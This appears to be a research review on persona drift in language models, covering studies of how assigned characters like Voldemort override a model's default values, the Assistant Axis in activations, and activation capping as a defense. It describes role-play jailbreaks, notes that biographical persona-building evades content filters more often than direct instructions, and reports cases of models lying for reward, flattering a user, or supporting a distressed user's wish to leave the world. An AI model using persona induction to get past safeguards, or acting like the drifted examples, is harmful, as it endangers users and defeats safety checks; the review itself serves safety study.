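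The idea of dilution goes back to *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024). The researchers had two copies of Llama 2 70B talk to each other under different system prompts. Within eight rounds, the copy they were testing followed its own prompt less and began following the other copy's. In a smaller Llama 2 model, they measured attention, the weight a model gives to each earlier token when it produces the next one. In the attention head they examined, the share going to the system prompt dropped sharply from one turn to the next but stayed nearly level within each reply. If length alone diluted the prompt, the share should also have fallen during replies. The researchers note that the loss of attention and the drift happened together, which doesn't prove that one caused the other.

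*ContextEcho* gives another reason to doubt that length is the main cause. It compared real coding sessions with meaningless filler of the same length and found that the real sessions changed the Assistant's manner more. Shuffled parts of a session, or a session from an unrelated project, had a similar effect to the original. The change was already present at the first checkpoint. In a September 2026 extension, the change was large in Claude Opus 5 and close to zero in GPT-6. The size of the effect is uncertain because five judge models disagreed even about its average direction. The study also assigned no persona, so the result is only indirect evidence about characters like Lestat.

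The best evidence that a model's earlier replies affect its later ones comes from a different task, answering questions about videos. In *The Cost of Conversation* (2026), deleting the models' earlier replies from the conversation raised later accuracy in all six models tested, by 2.4 to 12.1 percentage points, and wrong earlier replies made later answers more likely to be wrong. A similar test for personas would replace the default-sounding replies in a saved dialogue with in-character replies of the same length, then ask the test questions again.

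*The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (Fraile Navarro, 2026) studied an assistant called Paul, which ran on Claude Opus 4.5 and received regular automated messages to check whether anything needed doing. A software fault dropped Paul's description from the system prompt after the first turn but kept the conversation, which made it possible to separate the two. After that, the assistant began to refer to Paul as someone else.

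In the experiments that followed, the agent kept the persona in all 46 tests that included the description on every turn, even when the original conversation was replayed word for word. Without the description, the result depended on the preceding conversation. After a single automated message, the agent failed in some way in all ten sessions, and in eight of them it treated Paul as a different person. The results were no worse after fifteen automated exchanges. After a conversation with a human that included many details about Paul, the agent did not treat him as a different person in any of 20 sessions.

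These results suggest that default-like replies don't gradually build up, at least over short sessions. The model kept its assigned identity while the persona prompt was present, and a conversation about the persona could preserve that identity for a while after the prompt was gone. But the study tested only one model for at most 15 automated exchanges, and it didn't measure style or refusals. Over a hundred rounds, an agent may still call itself Paul while its replies become more like the Assistant's.

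### Repeating the persona

If dilution causes the fading, repeating the description should help. Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Prompting Against Persona Drift* with newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. The models again played students with ADHD, this time over 14 rounds. Without repetition, the average symptom score fell from 27.5 to 7.6 on a 54-point scale, so personas still fade in newer models.

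Repeating the full description every few rounds slowed the later decline by 35–38%, and a two-sentence reminder to stay in character slowed it by 22–27%. The full description worked somewhat better, as the dilution account predicts, but neither method stopped the decline. This failure isn't strong evidence against dilution, because each repeat applied to only one reply and then disappeared from the context. The score rose by an average of 0.8 points in stretches that included a repeat of the full description and fell by an average of 5.2 in stretches without one, although the latter included the steep initial decline.

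A third method worked much better, slowing the decline by 87%. A separate model compared the student's recent behaviour with its behaviour at the start, then wrote two to four sentences about what to correct. These corrections were shorter than the full description, so their advantage came from their content rather than from the amount of persona text.

None of these newer experiments on assigned personas measured refusals, so they don't show whether repeating Lestat's description would only preserve the way he talks or also keep the model more willing to help with harmful requests.

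## Speaking as a character without sharing its values

When its prompt contained 32 facts about the life of Lord Voldemort, the murderous wizard of the Harry Potter books, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 introduced itself as Voldemort but refused to explain how a leader could silence critical journalists. When a two-sentence system prompt told it to be Voldemort, it recommended turning the public against the journalists. Berczi and colleagues released *Personascope* in June 2026 to measure separately whether a model takes on a character's identity (identity adoption) and whether its values change (value drift).

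### Thirty items and two scores

Personascope runs 30 test items on each combination of a model, a persona and a way of inducing the persona. Each item has a prompt and a rubric. GPT-4.1 judges whether each answer meets the rubric, and the item's score is the share of runs in which it does, from 0 to 1.

The identity score combines five measures, including how often the model identifies itself as the persona and whether it denies playing a role. In one item, the model is told to step out of any character and say who it is, "speaking as the language model you actually are". If it still answers as Voldemort, the answer scores 1.

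Five of the value drift score's six components cover refusals of harmful requests and answers to moral questions, such as what society should do about people who can't contribute economically. The sixth covers claims to knowledge. The model writes a short Python function in character, and the user then asks whether its knowledge of Python, a language that dates from 1991, has limits. A model playing Voldemort scores 1 if it claims to know Python and stays in voice.

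So value drift here mostly means drift towards harm. Marie Curie, the harmless persona in the experiment, scored near zero even when the model adopted her identity deeply. We can't tell from this whether the model took on Curie's values, because they would hardly register on this scale. The same is true of a ship's captain who docked a sailor's pay for oversleeping.

The main experiment used four personas (Voldemort, Stalin, Darth Vader and Curie) on GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers induced the personas with biographical examples or a system prompt. For Voldemort and Stalin on GPT-4.1, they also tried plain fine-tuning and fine-tuning that tied the persona to a tag.

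### Two sentences against 32 examples

The table gives both scores for GPT-4.1 as Voldemort.

| Method | Identity adoption | Value drift |
|---|---|---|
| 32 biographical examples | 0.48 | 0.09 |
| Fine-tuning tied to a tag, tag present | 0.59 | 0.09 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 0.72 | 0.41 |
| "You are Lord Voldemort." | 0.85 | 0.18 |
| Two-sentence system prompt | 0.99 | 0.64 |

The two-sentence prompt matched or beat plain fine-tuning on every identity measure for both Stalin and Voldemort, although fine-tuning produced more drift on a few value measures. One reader doubted the result because work on Open Character Training, a more thorough method of training a character into a model, had found that prompted personas could be much weaker under adversarial questions. Personascope tests the persona's identity under five kinds of pressure, but a more determined questioner might still find a difference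 between the two methods.

The amount of text doesn't explain the order in the table. Four words raised identity adoption more than 32 examples did. The largest change in values came from the two-sentence prompt's instruction to speak in Voldemort's voice and answer every question in character. Compared with the bare name, that prompt raised identity adoption by 0.14 and value drift by 0.46. Three rewordings that kept an instruction to play the character scored 0.91 to 0.96 for identity adoption and 0.56 to 0.66 for value drift.

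This is good evidence that more persona text doesn't always mean more override, though length may still have an effect within one kind of context. The researchers tested 4 and 32 biographical examples, but they didn't compare a two-sentence description with a page-long one. The result for the bare name shows how such a comparison could mislead. If only the long description told the model to stay in character, that one line could produce most of the difference.

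Content filters flag examples less often than direct instructions, which helps someone trying to get around a model's safeguards. Kim and colleagues found that filters flagged 3% of inputs that built up a persona from biographical facts, compared with 24–33% of equivalent direct instructions.

### Adoption without drift

Most configurations had high identity adoption and low value drift. The researchers also tested two personas they hadn't created. One, Spiral, appears in GPT-4o in response to a short, recursive prompt. It scored 0.81 for identity, yet the model refused all 40 harmful requests and scored 96 and 94 out of 100 on two sets of alignment questions.

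Thor came from a model that had become broadly misaligned in a study of reward hacking by the UK's AI Security Institute. With a system prompt that waived ethical constraints, the model called itself Thor all eight times, but its identity score was only 0.51 because it slipped back into the Assistant's manner. It also refused all 40 harmful requests.

No configuration combined high value drift with low identity adoption, and Berczi and colleagues conclude that behaviour didn't change unless the model adopted the identity. But every configuration was meant to induce a particular character, so the experiment was unlikely to show behaviour changing without one. Gemini 3 Pro had already recommended gambling one's savings after a prompt that named no character and gave examples of false answers about matadors and the human brain.

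### How far to trust the scores

Most configurations had only eight samples per question, so one different answer can change that question's result by 0.125. The four main Voldemort configurations had 32 samples per question. The published confidence intervals also leave out variation between fine-tuning runs and between wordings of the persona prompt.

GPT-4.1 was both the judge and one of the models under test. When Claude Haiku 4.5 rescored the four main Voldemort configurations, the identity scores changed by no more than 0.01, and value drift under the system prompt fell from 0.64 to 0.58. Serious judge bias is therefore unlikely for Voldemort, but the researchers didn't repeat the check for other characters.

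The wording of the test questions is a bigger problem. Early versions were leading. When the researchers used more open questions, the score for Voldemort explaining modern knowledge in character fell from 0.94 to 0.55. The rate at which tag-triggered personas acknowledged playing a role fell from 0.95 to 0.45, and one effect in the tag-trained model fell from 0.80 to zero. The headline scores use the open questions, but because wording changed the results this much, small differences between configurations deserve little weight.

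Individual transcripts can mislead too. The tag-trained Voldemort recommended restrictive media laws against journalists, although its value drift score was no higher than that of the version that refused. In another transcript, the system-prompt Voldemort refused a request about dangerous chemicals at turn 3 but gave advice on suppressing the press at turn 9. Berczi and colleagues present this as gradual erosion. But the two requests differed, and the same prompt had produced advice on silencing journalists without any lead-up.

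### What characters do in a story

Evidence for a similar gap comes from characters who have to make choices with consequences. In *ANIMASK*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) stopped 40 short stories and drama scripts partway through and had six newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, play the characters from there. They interviewed the characters during the play to check that the personas were still present. At each of 3,846 decisions, they also recorded what the model did without the persona, given only the character's name, location and factual memories. A judge model rated how forceful each action was on a five-step scale, from yielding to crossing a line by force, threat or deception.

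In the interviews, the personas were present throughout, with average scores between 87 and 96 out of 100. But at about three-quarters of the decisions, the model's choice without the persona was already one the persona would accept. Adding the persona changed the action to one that fit the character but differed in strength at 16–18% of decisions in five models and 7% in Gemini 3.7 Flash. When the persona called for crossing a line, the character did something milder a fifth of the time.

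One character, Isolde, placed her own supremacy above any moral restraint and affirmed this perfectly in every interview. But when a decision called for force, she backed down, as the model did without her persona.

Interview scores didn't predict how much a persona would change the model's choices. But the analysis included only characters that had passed the interviews, and nearly all their scores were high, so even a real relationship would be hard to detect. The comparison may also understate what personas do, because a model with Isolde's name and memories in the middle of her story isn't the ordinary Assistant, even without the persona. Models without a persona still crossed a line at 66% of the decisions where the persona called for it.

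Zhang and colleagues add a distinction that helps interpret the Personascope result. Low value drift can mean that the model kept its default values where the character's differed, as with Isolde, or that the two sets of values never differed, which is more likely for Curie.

### Why facts about Hitler did more

The low value drift from examples seems to conflict with an earlier result from the same group. Berczi and colleagues had used harmless facts about Hitler to lower Llama's alignment score from about 92 to about 53. Differences in the models, measures and personas explain much of the apparent conflict.

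The 0.09 for value drift comes from GPT-4.1, whose alignment score had fallen only to 70–80 in the Hitler experiment. But the choice of model can't be the whole explanation, because Llama responded to the Voldemort examples much as GPT-4.1 did.

The earlier score came from questions that invite a dictator's opinions, and Llama's score fell much less on a more varied set. Personascope's value score also covers what the model would do as ruler of the world, but it adds requests for help with harmful acts. A list of someone's tastes and habits is unlikely to make the model grant those requests. If the score's six components count equally, a 20-point fall on one adds only about 0.03 to the total.

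The identity measures differ as well. The Hitler experiment measured identity only with questions about name, birth and parents. Personascope also tests whether the model stays in character under pressure, and models with personas induced by examples usually gave the persona's name but dropped the role when asked. A model that fully adopted the identity in the Hitler experiment could therefore score near 0.5 in Personascope.

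The characters probably matter too. Hitler's views on women, power and politics are well documented, while Voldemort's views on most such subjects are not. Testing one model with each set of facts on both sets of questions would show how much each difference contributes.

### Why Claude stayed closer to the Assistant

Under the Voldemort system prompt, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.35 for identity adoption, compared with 0.96 for Llama and 0.99 for GPT-4.1. Biographical examples barely changed Claude's score. Claude rarely refused the identity questions, but it often answered them as the Assistant. It identified as Voldemort at a rate of 0.43, compared with 0.95 for GPT-4.1.

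Berczi and colleagues conjecture that Anthropic's character and safety training suppress assigned personas. They compared finished models from different companies, which differ in much more than character training, and had no version of Claude without that training.

*Too Good to be Bad* (Yi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) offers some support. The researchers had models play 800 characters and scored how well the portrayals matched the characters' profiles. The average score fell from 3.21 for moral paragons to 2.62 for villains. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked 10th and Claude Opus 4.1 ranked 16th of 18 entries at playing villains. But Sonnet scored 3.37 with flawed but well-meaning characters, well above the average of 3.14.

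Yi and colleagues attribute models' poor portrayals of villains to safety training, which would explain why models often made scheming villains shout instead of scheme. But DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-Max had the two lowest scores for villains. Scores fell most between flawed heroes and egoists, who aren't outright malicious, so a trained aversion to harm can't be the only cause.

Claude's moral answers are not unusually fixed when it plays ordinary personas. In *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025) gave 15 models 100 personas and a 30-question moral questionnaire, asking each question ten times. The Claude models, including Haiku 4.5, were about 30 times as consistent as the least consistent families when they answered repeatedly as the same persona, but this measures how steadily a model plays a part, which could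 be a cruel one.

How much a model's answers changed from one persona to another is a closer measure of value drift. By this measure, the most changeable model varied only 1.6 times as much as the least changeable, with no clear difference between model families. Costa and colleagues infer that post-training determines consistency, while pre-training determines how far personas shift moral answers. This is also a conjecture, because the study covered only 15 models and did not compare the same model before and after post-training.

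Claude may resist some identities but not others. In *Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it*, a July 2026 follow-up that used Personascope, Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted the identity of Kimi, a Chinese AI model, in all ten runs. That identity did not require it to deny being an AI assistant, whereas Voldemort's would. The comparison is only suggestive, because the follow-up used a different Claude model and an easier test.

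The follow-up also found that a new name can change one model's behaviour without changing another's. GLM 5.2, also from China, gave uncensored answers to politically sensitive questions about China 17% of the time by default and 85% when told it was Claude. Western models gave uncensored answers more than 95% of the time under every name, including the names of Chinese models.

Some apparent effects of a persona come from having any system prompt at all. GLM lied for a promised reward in 63–69% of runs with an empty system prompt, but in 22% when told it was Claude. A prompt containing only the date lowered the rate to 43%, and other assistant identities lowered it to 20–40%. Without those controls, the whole drop would have looked like an effect of Claude's values.

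### Does the model treat the character as a part?

A model that speaks and acts as Voldemort could be treating him as a role, or it could have taken the persona as its own. A reader who tried to repeat the group's earlier experiments raised this question about them. The reader put 15 questions and answers about Hitler in a prompt for Llama 3.3 70B and then asked about gender roles. In one reply, Llama wrote that the user seemed to be piecing together someone's profile and that it needed more context. In another, it inferred that the person came from early twentieth-century Germany or Austria and probably held traditional views, which it described as someone else's. The reader took these replies as a sign that the model was following an implicit instruction to role-play.

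Berczi and colleagues replied that they had seen the same thing and that inducing a persona with examples "is largely role-play". They still count it as persona selection, because many models then behave as the character would. Their early experiments suggested that fine-tuned personas are more often "realized". They take this term from the philosopher David Chalmers, and it means that the model does more than pretend to have the persona. They had also found cases where the model showed no awareness of imitating anyone.

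The reader's format may have encouraged Llama to comment from the outside, because all the facts were in the user's message, like a document about a third person. Kim and colleagues presented the facts as ordinary conversational turns, which makes a first-person continuation more natural.

A model's denial that it is acting is inconclusive evidence that it has adopted a persona. Personascope counts such a denial towards identity adoption, but an instruction to answer every question in character is also an instruction to deny the role. A model that is only playing Voldemort, but plays him thoroughly, could score 0.99. Fine-tuning on biographical facts includes no such instruction, so the 0.72 from plain fine-tuning may be better evidence of a persona the model takes as its own.

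A stronger test is whether the model defends the character's claims when challenged. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Llama asserted false claims that historical figures would have believed, and the user replied that many experts disagreed. After fine-tuning on in-character answers, Llama defended the claims 14% of the time. A version that had become broadly misaligned through training on bad data defended its own false claims 56% of the time. Internal measurements of what the model represented as true also changed much less after the in-character training than after the training on bad data.

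One transcript shows Darwin withdrawing a claim about the ether, the substance once thought to carry light, while still speaking as Darwin. That could be good acting, since the persona prompt described him as modest and inclined to hedge. But the same fine-tuned characters defended true claims from their era 65% of the time, so modesty can't explain most of the difference. The evidence favours role-play as the explanation for factual beliefs, though a model might treat a character's values differently.

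Other signs of an actor behind the character are harder to interpret. *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (2026) reports that in most replies, open models used information their characters couldn't perceive, even though most of the models could identify what the characters perceived. The models leaked nearly as much when they wrote the lines in the role of the scene's author, so the leaks don't show whether a model has adopted the character as its own. *The assistant in disguise* found internal features associated with characters who kept their identities but picked up Assistant habits, such as repeatedly offering help. The Assistant may still be active in these cases, or the model may have learned to make most characters helpful.

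Recognising that it is playing a part doesn't make a model safe. One of the Voldemort prompts explicitly told GPT-4.1 to "roleplay", and the model's value drift was still 0.56.

An experiment to settle the dispute needs a situation in which a model playing a role would behave differently from one that has adopted the persona as its own. For example, the prompt could cast the model as Voldemort, provide a tool that appears to send real emails, and give him a reason to use it for blackmail. A model that is only playing a part should keep his voice but decline to send the email, whereas one that has adopted his aims should send it. The prompt would have to leave out any instruction to stay in character, because the model might otherwise send the email just to follow that instruction. Repeating the test with an email tool that the prompt describes as fictional would show whether the model refuses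 because the consequences seem real or because it avoids blackmail even in a story.

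## Measuring distance from the default inside the model

Personascope and ANIMASK assess a persona from the text a model produces. Lu and colleagues instead examined models' activations and found a direction with the default Assistant at one end and ghosts, bards and hermits at the other. A model's position along this direction roughly measures how far it has moved from its default, even when nobody has assigned it a persona. The study used Google's Gemma 2 27B, Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B.

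### From 275 roles to one direction

The researchers started with 275 roles, such as editor, gamer, oracle and hive. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote five short system prompts for each role, and the model under study answered 240 questions with each prompt, giving 1,200 answers per role. Different characters should answer these questions differently. One question is how the model views people who take credit for others' work.

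GPT-4.1 mini then sorted the answers. In full role-playing, the answering model never mentioned being an AI. In partial role-playing, it still called itself an AI but showed some of the role's traits. The researchers discarded answers with no role-playing and, for the rest, averaged the activations at a middle layer over every token of the answer. The result is a role vector, a list of several thousand numbers. A role could have one vector for full role-playing and another for partial, so each model ended up with between 377 and 463 vectors.

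Principal component analysis treats the vectors as a cloud of points. It finds the line along which the cloud is most spread out, then the line at right angles to it with the next most spread, and so on. Four lines captured 70% of the variation between roles in Gemma, eight in Qwen and 19 in Llama. If the roles differed in hundreds of unrelated ways, it would take hundreds of lines to describe the cloud.

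The longest line had nearly the same meaning in all three models. Evaluators, reviewers and consultants were towards one end, and bohemians, tricksters and ghosts were towards the other. The researchers also averaged the model's activations when it answered the same questions as itself, without playing a role. On a scale where the two most extreme roles are at 0 and 1, this average was only 0.03 from the consultants' end. On the other main lines, it was much nearer the middle, at least 0.27 from either end. Inside these models, characters therefore seem to differ most in how much they resemble the Assistant.

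The analysis found this line without using the default answers, which makes the result more convincing. But the partial role-playing may have helped produce it. The same role can have two vectors, one from answers that mention being an AI and one from answers that don't. These differ mainly in how much of the Assistant is left, so many such pairs would spread the vectors out in that direction.

In another model, Llama 3.1 70B, the longest line didn't clearly separate Assistant-like roles from the rest. Lu and colleagues therefore recommend defining the Assistant Axis more directly, as the average activation of the default Assistant minus the average of the fully role-played vectors. In the three main models, this axis had a cosine similarity above 0.71 with the longest line at the middle layer (1 means identical directions, and unrelated ones are close to 0). An activation's position along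 the axis, called its projection, is a single number that is high near the Assistant and low far from it.

To check that the direction affects behaviour, the researchers steered the models along it. When prompted to be an economist and asked where it came from, Qwen normally replied that Alibaba had developed it. Steered away from the Assistant, it instead replied that it was born in São Paulo. Stronger steering often produced mystical, theatrical prose, whatever the role. Steering base models towards the Assistant made them complete "My job is to" more often with the work of therapists and consultants and less often with a religious purpose. Much of the axis therefore seems to come from pre-training, as the persona selection model would predict.

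The mystical prose suggests that the axis partly measures writing style. *Many Are My Names* (2026), which examined individual features of a model's activations, offers some support. It suggests that the features separating the Assistant from role-played personas partly overlap with those separating the Assistant from storytelling. The paper used a similar axis as a measuring scale, but didn't treat it as the single true Assistant direction. If the axis does partly measure style, a ship's captain who talks plainly about cargo might score closer to the Assistant than one who talks about the sea in verse, even if both deny being an AI.

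### Distance and harm

To test whether distance from the default leads to harm, the researchers paired each of the 275 roles with ten questions unrelated to the role or to anything harmful, and recorded the position of each of the 2,750 opening answers on the axis. They then followed every opening with each of 440 harmful questions and counted how often the model gave a harmful answer. The further the opening answer was from the Assistant, the more often harmful answers followed, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52.

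Squaring these correlations shows that distance accounts for about 15% to 27% of the differences between openings. Much of the rest depends on who the character is. The angel and the demon were about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. The angel's prompt, quoted in Anthropic's summary of the research, describes a celestial guardian of "pure benevolence".

Openings near the Assistant very rarely led to harm, while those far away led to either a lot or very little, an asymmetry that a correlation doesn't capture. Distance makes harmful behaviour possible, but whether it happens depends on the content of the role. Personascope showed a similar split, with Marie Curie's identity producing almost no value drift.

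But the roles nearest the Assistant are ones like tutor and reviewer, which may be safe because of the roles themselves rather than their closeness to the Assistant. Steering helps to separate these explanations because it changes a model's position without changing its prompt. Lu and colleagues tried this with 1,100 prompts that cast the model as a character willing to help with some kind of harm. Without steering, the models gave harmful answers to between 65.3% and 88.5% of the prompts, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% when they got the questions without the characters. Steering towards the Assistant greatly reduced harmful answers. The models sometimes refused, but they usually gave harmless advice on the same subject. Steering away from the Assistant slightly increased harmful answers.

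Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, found the same imbalance in Qwen. They used one well-known role-play jailbreak in nine languages and measured how often the model gave clear and useful help with a harmful request. The rate was 51.1% without steering, 22.9% with a strong push towards the Assistant and 57.7% with a somewhat weaker push away, although it could have risen much further. Once a harmful character was in place, moving the model further from the Assistant added little harm, which also suggests that the character matters more than the distance.

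The AI developer Reflection trains its model to keep its identity, partly because of evidence that departures from the Assistant persona predict misaligned behaviour (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026).

### Drift with no persona assigned

Lu and colleagues then used the axis to follow conversations that began with no system prompt. Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-5 played the user, with a backstory and a topic. One user was a graduate student who felt paralysed whenever an advisor gave minor feedback. There were 100 conversations, each up to 15 turns long, in each of four areas: coding, writing, therapy-like talk and philosophical discussion of AI.

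The models mostly stayed close to the Assistant in coding and writing conversations but ended up much further away in therapy-like and philosophical ones. This happened in all three models and with all three simulated users. Gemma also drifted somewhat in writing conversations, probably because users asked for particular creative voices, and Llama moved furthest when the subject was whether AI has subjective experience.

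A model can therefore move away from its default without any persona description. This tended to happen when users demanded that it reflect on its own workings or describe what its experience is like, made emotional disclosures, or asked it to write in a specific voice. Technical questions, editing, practical advice and clearly bounded tasks kept it near the Assistant.

The researchers also give examples of what can happen when a model drifts. As one simulated user became convinced that Qwen was waking up, the model stopped hedging and called the user "a pioneer of the new kind of mind". In another conversation, Llama presented itself as a distressed user's special companion and then supported the user's wish to leave the world behind, missing signs of a mental health emergency. Because the researchers selected these conversations, the examples show that drift can accompany serious harm but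 not how often it does.

The finding that models are stable in coding may not hold in much longer sessions. The real sessions in *ContextEcho* had between 28 and 2,484 user turns. In the session it used to compare models, 17 of the 23 models lost at least 0.30 points on a 0-to-3 scale of how much their answers sounded like the Assistant. One model named Python as its favourite programming language, though it would normally say it had no preferences. But the study measured the wording of answers, not activations, so a model might name a favourite language while its activations stay in the Assistant's usual range.

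### The latest message or the whole conversation

According to Anthropic's summary, models drift "steadily" in therapy-like and philosophical conversations. This could be because each message moves the model a little further from where it already was. It could also be because the latest message largely determines the model's position and users' messages become more intense as the conversation goes on.

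Suppose a coding question normally puts the model at 8 on the axis. If drift accumulates and each anguished message subtracts 1, three of them bring the model down to 5, and it stays there after a coding question that has no effect on its position. If only the latest message sets the position, and an anguished message puts the model at 3, the model drops to 3 after the first anguished message and returns to 8 at the next coding question.

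To see which account fits better, Lu and colleagues turned about 15,000 user messages per model into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. They used each embedding to predict the position of the model's next reply and, separately, the change in position from the previous reply. The embeddings explained 53% to 77% of the variation in position, but only about 10% of the variation in the change.

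Steady accumulation would tend to produce the opposite result. Each message would determine the size of the next step, but the model's position would also depend on all the earlier messages. A model that had received ten anguished messages would be much further from the Assistant than one that had received two, even if the latest message was the same.

The regression doesn't rule out accumulation, though. The data combined conversations from all four areas, so knowing only whether a message was about code or grief would already help a good deal in predicting position. The researchers also point out that users' messages depend on what came before, so an embedding can contain indirect information about the history. And if each step is small compared with the random variation between replies, no method would predict the steps well. A better test would put the same message after histories of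 different lengths and kinds, as dialogue conditioning does for assigned characters.

One case study suggests that the conversation history has some influence. The opening message cast Qwen as a criminal, and its projection dropped. Questions about the character's background lowered it further, while requests for ordinary explanations raised it. After enough of these explanations, the projection was back in the Assistant's range, and Qwen, which had consistently complied with earlier harmful requests, refused the next one in half of the runs. The projection moved in both directions, which is hard to reconcile with one-way drift. But it took more than one explanation to bring it back, and one should have been enough if only the latest message mattered.

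*ContextEcho* also found that the change in manner was easy to reverse. One short exchange, with a reminder of the model's identity and an example of the intended style, restored the Assistant's manner in nearly all the models tested. Tests with placebo exchanges suggested that the effect was a general reset of tone and didn't depend on the reminder itself.

If recent messages matter most, a model will stay far from its default in a long conversation only while the messages keep pulling it away. This fits Luz de Araujo and colleagues' finding that models moved back towards the default in long dialogues about recipes and travel plans. We can infer less from it about a long persona prompt, which stays in the context at every turn. Lu and colleagues didn't vary the length of their role prompts, so we can't tell from their data whether two pages about a captain would move a model further along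 the axis than two sentences.

### Putting a floor under the Assistant

Steering applies the same push to every token, even when the model is already acting as the Assistant, and a strong push can make ordinary answers worse. Lu and colleagues therefore developed activation capping, which acts only when the projection falls below a set value. In spite of its name, it works as a floor:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

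Here *h* is the activation at one layer, *v* is the Assistant Axis scaled to length 1, ⟨h, v⟩ is the projection and τ is the floor. Suppose the floor is 5. If the projection is 2, the minimum of 2 − 5 and 0 is −3. Subtracting −3 times *v* adds 3 units along the axis, which raises the projection to 5. If the projection is 7, the minimum of 7 − 5 and 0 is 0, so the activation doesn't change.

At the layer where it acts, capping changes only the activation's component along the axis. If the angel and the demon differ mainly in directions perpendicular to the axis, capping brings both closer to the Assistant without directly removing what makes one kind and the other cruel.

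Capping a single layer had little useful effect. The best settings capped eight of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. These settings reduced harmful answers to the prompts with harmful characters by nearly 60%, without lowering scores on four benchmarks of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. In its summary, Anthropic gives the reduction as roughly 50%.

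Cutting the original rates of 65.3–88.5% by 60% would still leave harmful answers to roughly 26–35% of the prompts, many times the rate without a harmful character. The result may also slightly overstate how well the method works, because the researchers appear to have chosen the layers and the floor using the same prompts and benchmarks that they used to report it.

Capping may also intervene more often than its description suggests. Anthropic calls it a "light-touch" method that acts only when activations leave the normal range. But the best floor was close to the Assistant's average projection, so many ordinary answers probably fall below it too. Capping did little damage to the abilities the benchmarks cover, but none of them measures role-playing, so it could make a model worse at playing an angel or a harmless sea captain without affecting its scores.

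The researchers also replayed the case-study conversations with capping. Qwen still accepted the criminal role but refused the harmful requests or suggested ethical alternatives. Here it kept some of the assigned identity, while its advice returned to the default. In the other conversations, the capped models hedged about AI consciousness and encouraged distressed users to seek support from other people. The replays reused the original user messages, so they don't show how a user would have reacted to the better replies.

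All three models in the study are dense, meaning they use all their weights for every token, and the researchers switched off Qwen's reasoning mode. Many current assistants activate only part of their network for each token and reason before they answer. The study doesn't show whether the axis or the floor would work as well in them.

### Other directions and other measurements

Researchers have found several persona directions besides the Assistant Axis. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) builds a vector for a compliant persona and treats it as distinct from both the Assistant Axis and the refusal direction. If that is right, a model could become more willing to comply without moving far along the Assistant Axis. *The Granularity Axis* (2026) applies the same kind of contrast to 75 social roles to look for a direction from individuals to large-scale roles. Lu and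 colleagues had already seen a similar direction in Qwen and Llama, where the second-longest line ran from collectives such as hives and swarms to individuals such as teenagers.

Role vectors can also be used to reduce sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) did this with the vectors that Lu and colleagues had released. According to *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), vectors for doubting and scrutinising personas have achieved 68% to 98% of the reduction produced by a vector made specifically to reduce sycophancy. That paper tried and failed to find a direction for giving in to a user's objections in two small models. It also warns that directions derived from small sets of examples can overfit them, which is a reason to test each direction on new examples.

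The measured distance also depends on which model's activations are used. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) used the axis to study the effects of fine-tuning. One fine-tuned model had moved about 0.06 standard deviations away from the Assistant when measured with the original model's activations, but about 0.63 when measured with its own. A claim that training kept a model near its default therefore means little unless it specifies which model's activations were used.

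### The axis in other languages

Yoo and colleagues tested whether the axis can be reproduced and whether it is the same in every language. They rebuilt the English axis in Qwen using only 30 roles and 50 questions, and the result had a cosine similarity of 0.964 to the published axis. Two independent runs of their smaller version matched each other about as closely, at 0.969. The direction itself therefore replicates well, at least in this model.

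They then built a separate axis for each of 30 other languages. Similarity to the English axis ranged from 0.911 for Spanish to 0.378 for Swahili, with an average of 0.743. Random error explains little of the Swahili result, because the axes from two Swahili runs had a similarity of 0.886. Similarity to English was generally higher for languages with more text on the web. Chinese was an exception at 0.62, even though the default and the role-played characters were further apart in Chinese than in any other language. GPT-5.6 Sol translated all the prompts and nobody checked the translations, so poor translation could account for some of the differences.

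These differences matter for capping because, in all 30 languages, the model's ordinary default state lay below the floor set from English data. A developer who applied that floor to every language would alter the Assistant's normal behaviour in Swahili or Spanish even when no persona was present. The choice of axis made less difference to steering. Pushing the model away from the Assistant along a language's own axis made it give harmful help 2.1 percentage points more often than pushing it along the English axis.

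In languages with less text (low-resource languages), the default state also lay closer to the role-playing end. Yoo and colleagues suggest that a smaller shift would therefore be enough to turn the model into another character, which could help explain why jailbreaks work better in these languages. In their data, however, the model fully adopted its assigned roles in 82% of answers in high-resource languages and only 38% in low-resource ones. If a shorter distance made a default easier to override, full role-playing should have been more common in the low-resource languages. The model's weaker command of those languages may partly explain both results, since it could leave both the default Assistant and the assigned characters less clearly defined.

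## Readers absorbed in stories, and how far models resemble them

People who get lost in a novel sometimes come away with different opinions, and one explanation is that they were too absorbed to argue with it. Experiments on readers and viewers partly support this explanation, but the effects are small, and few researchers have varied how much of a story people get. By analogy, a page-long persona about a ship's captain might prevent more of the Assistant's objections than a one-sentence persona would, though models differ from readers in ways that weaken the comparison.

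### Why people argue back

Counterarguing means thinking of objections to a message while reading or hearing it. A smoker who reads a leaflet about lung disease may think of a grandfather who smoked until he was ninety. Oschatz and Marker (2020), in *Long-term Persuasive Effects in Narrative Communication Research*, describe counterarguing as a defence. People who feel pressure to change their minds tend to resist it, usually by thinking of objections.

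Green and Brock's (2000) *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives* builds on the psychologist Daniel Gilbert's proposal that people believe what they read by default and need effort to disbelieve it. If that is right, people who lack the motive or the spare attention to object to a message will believe it.

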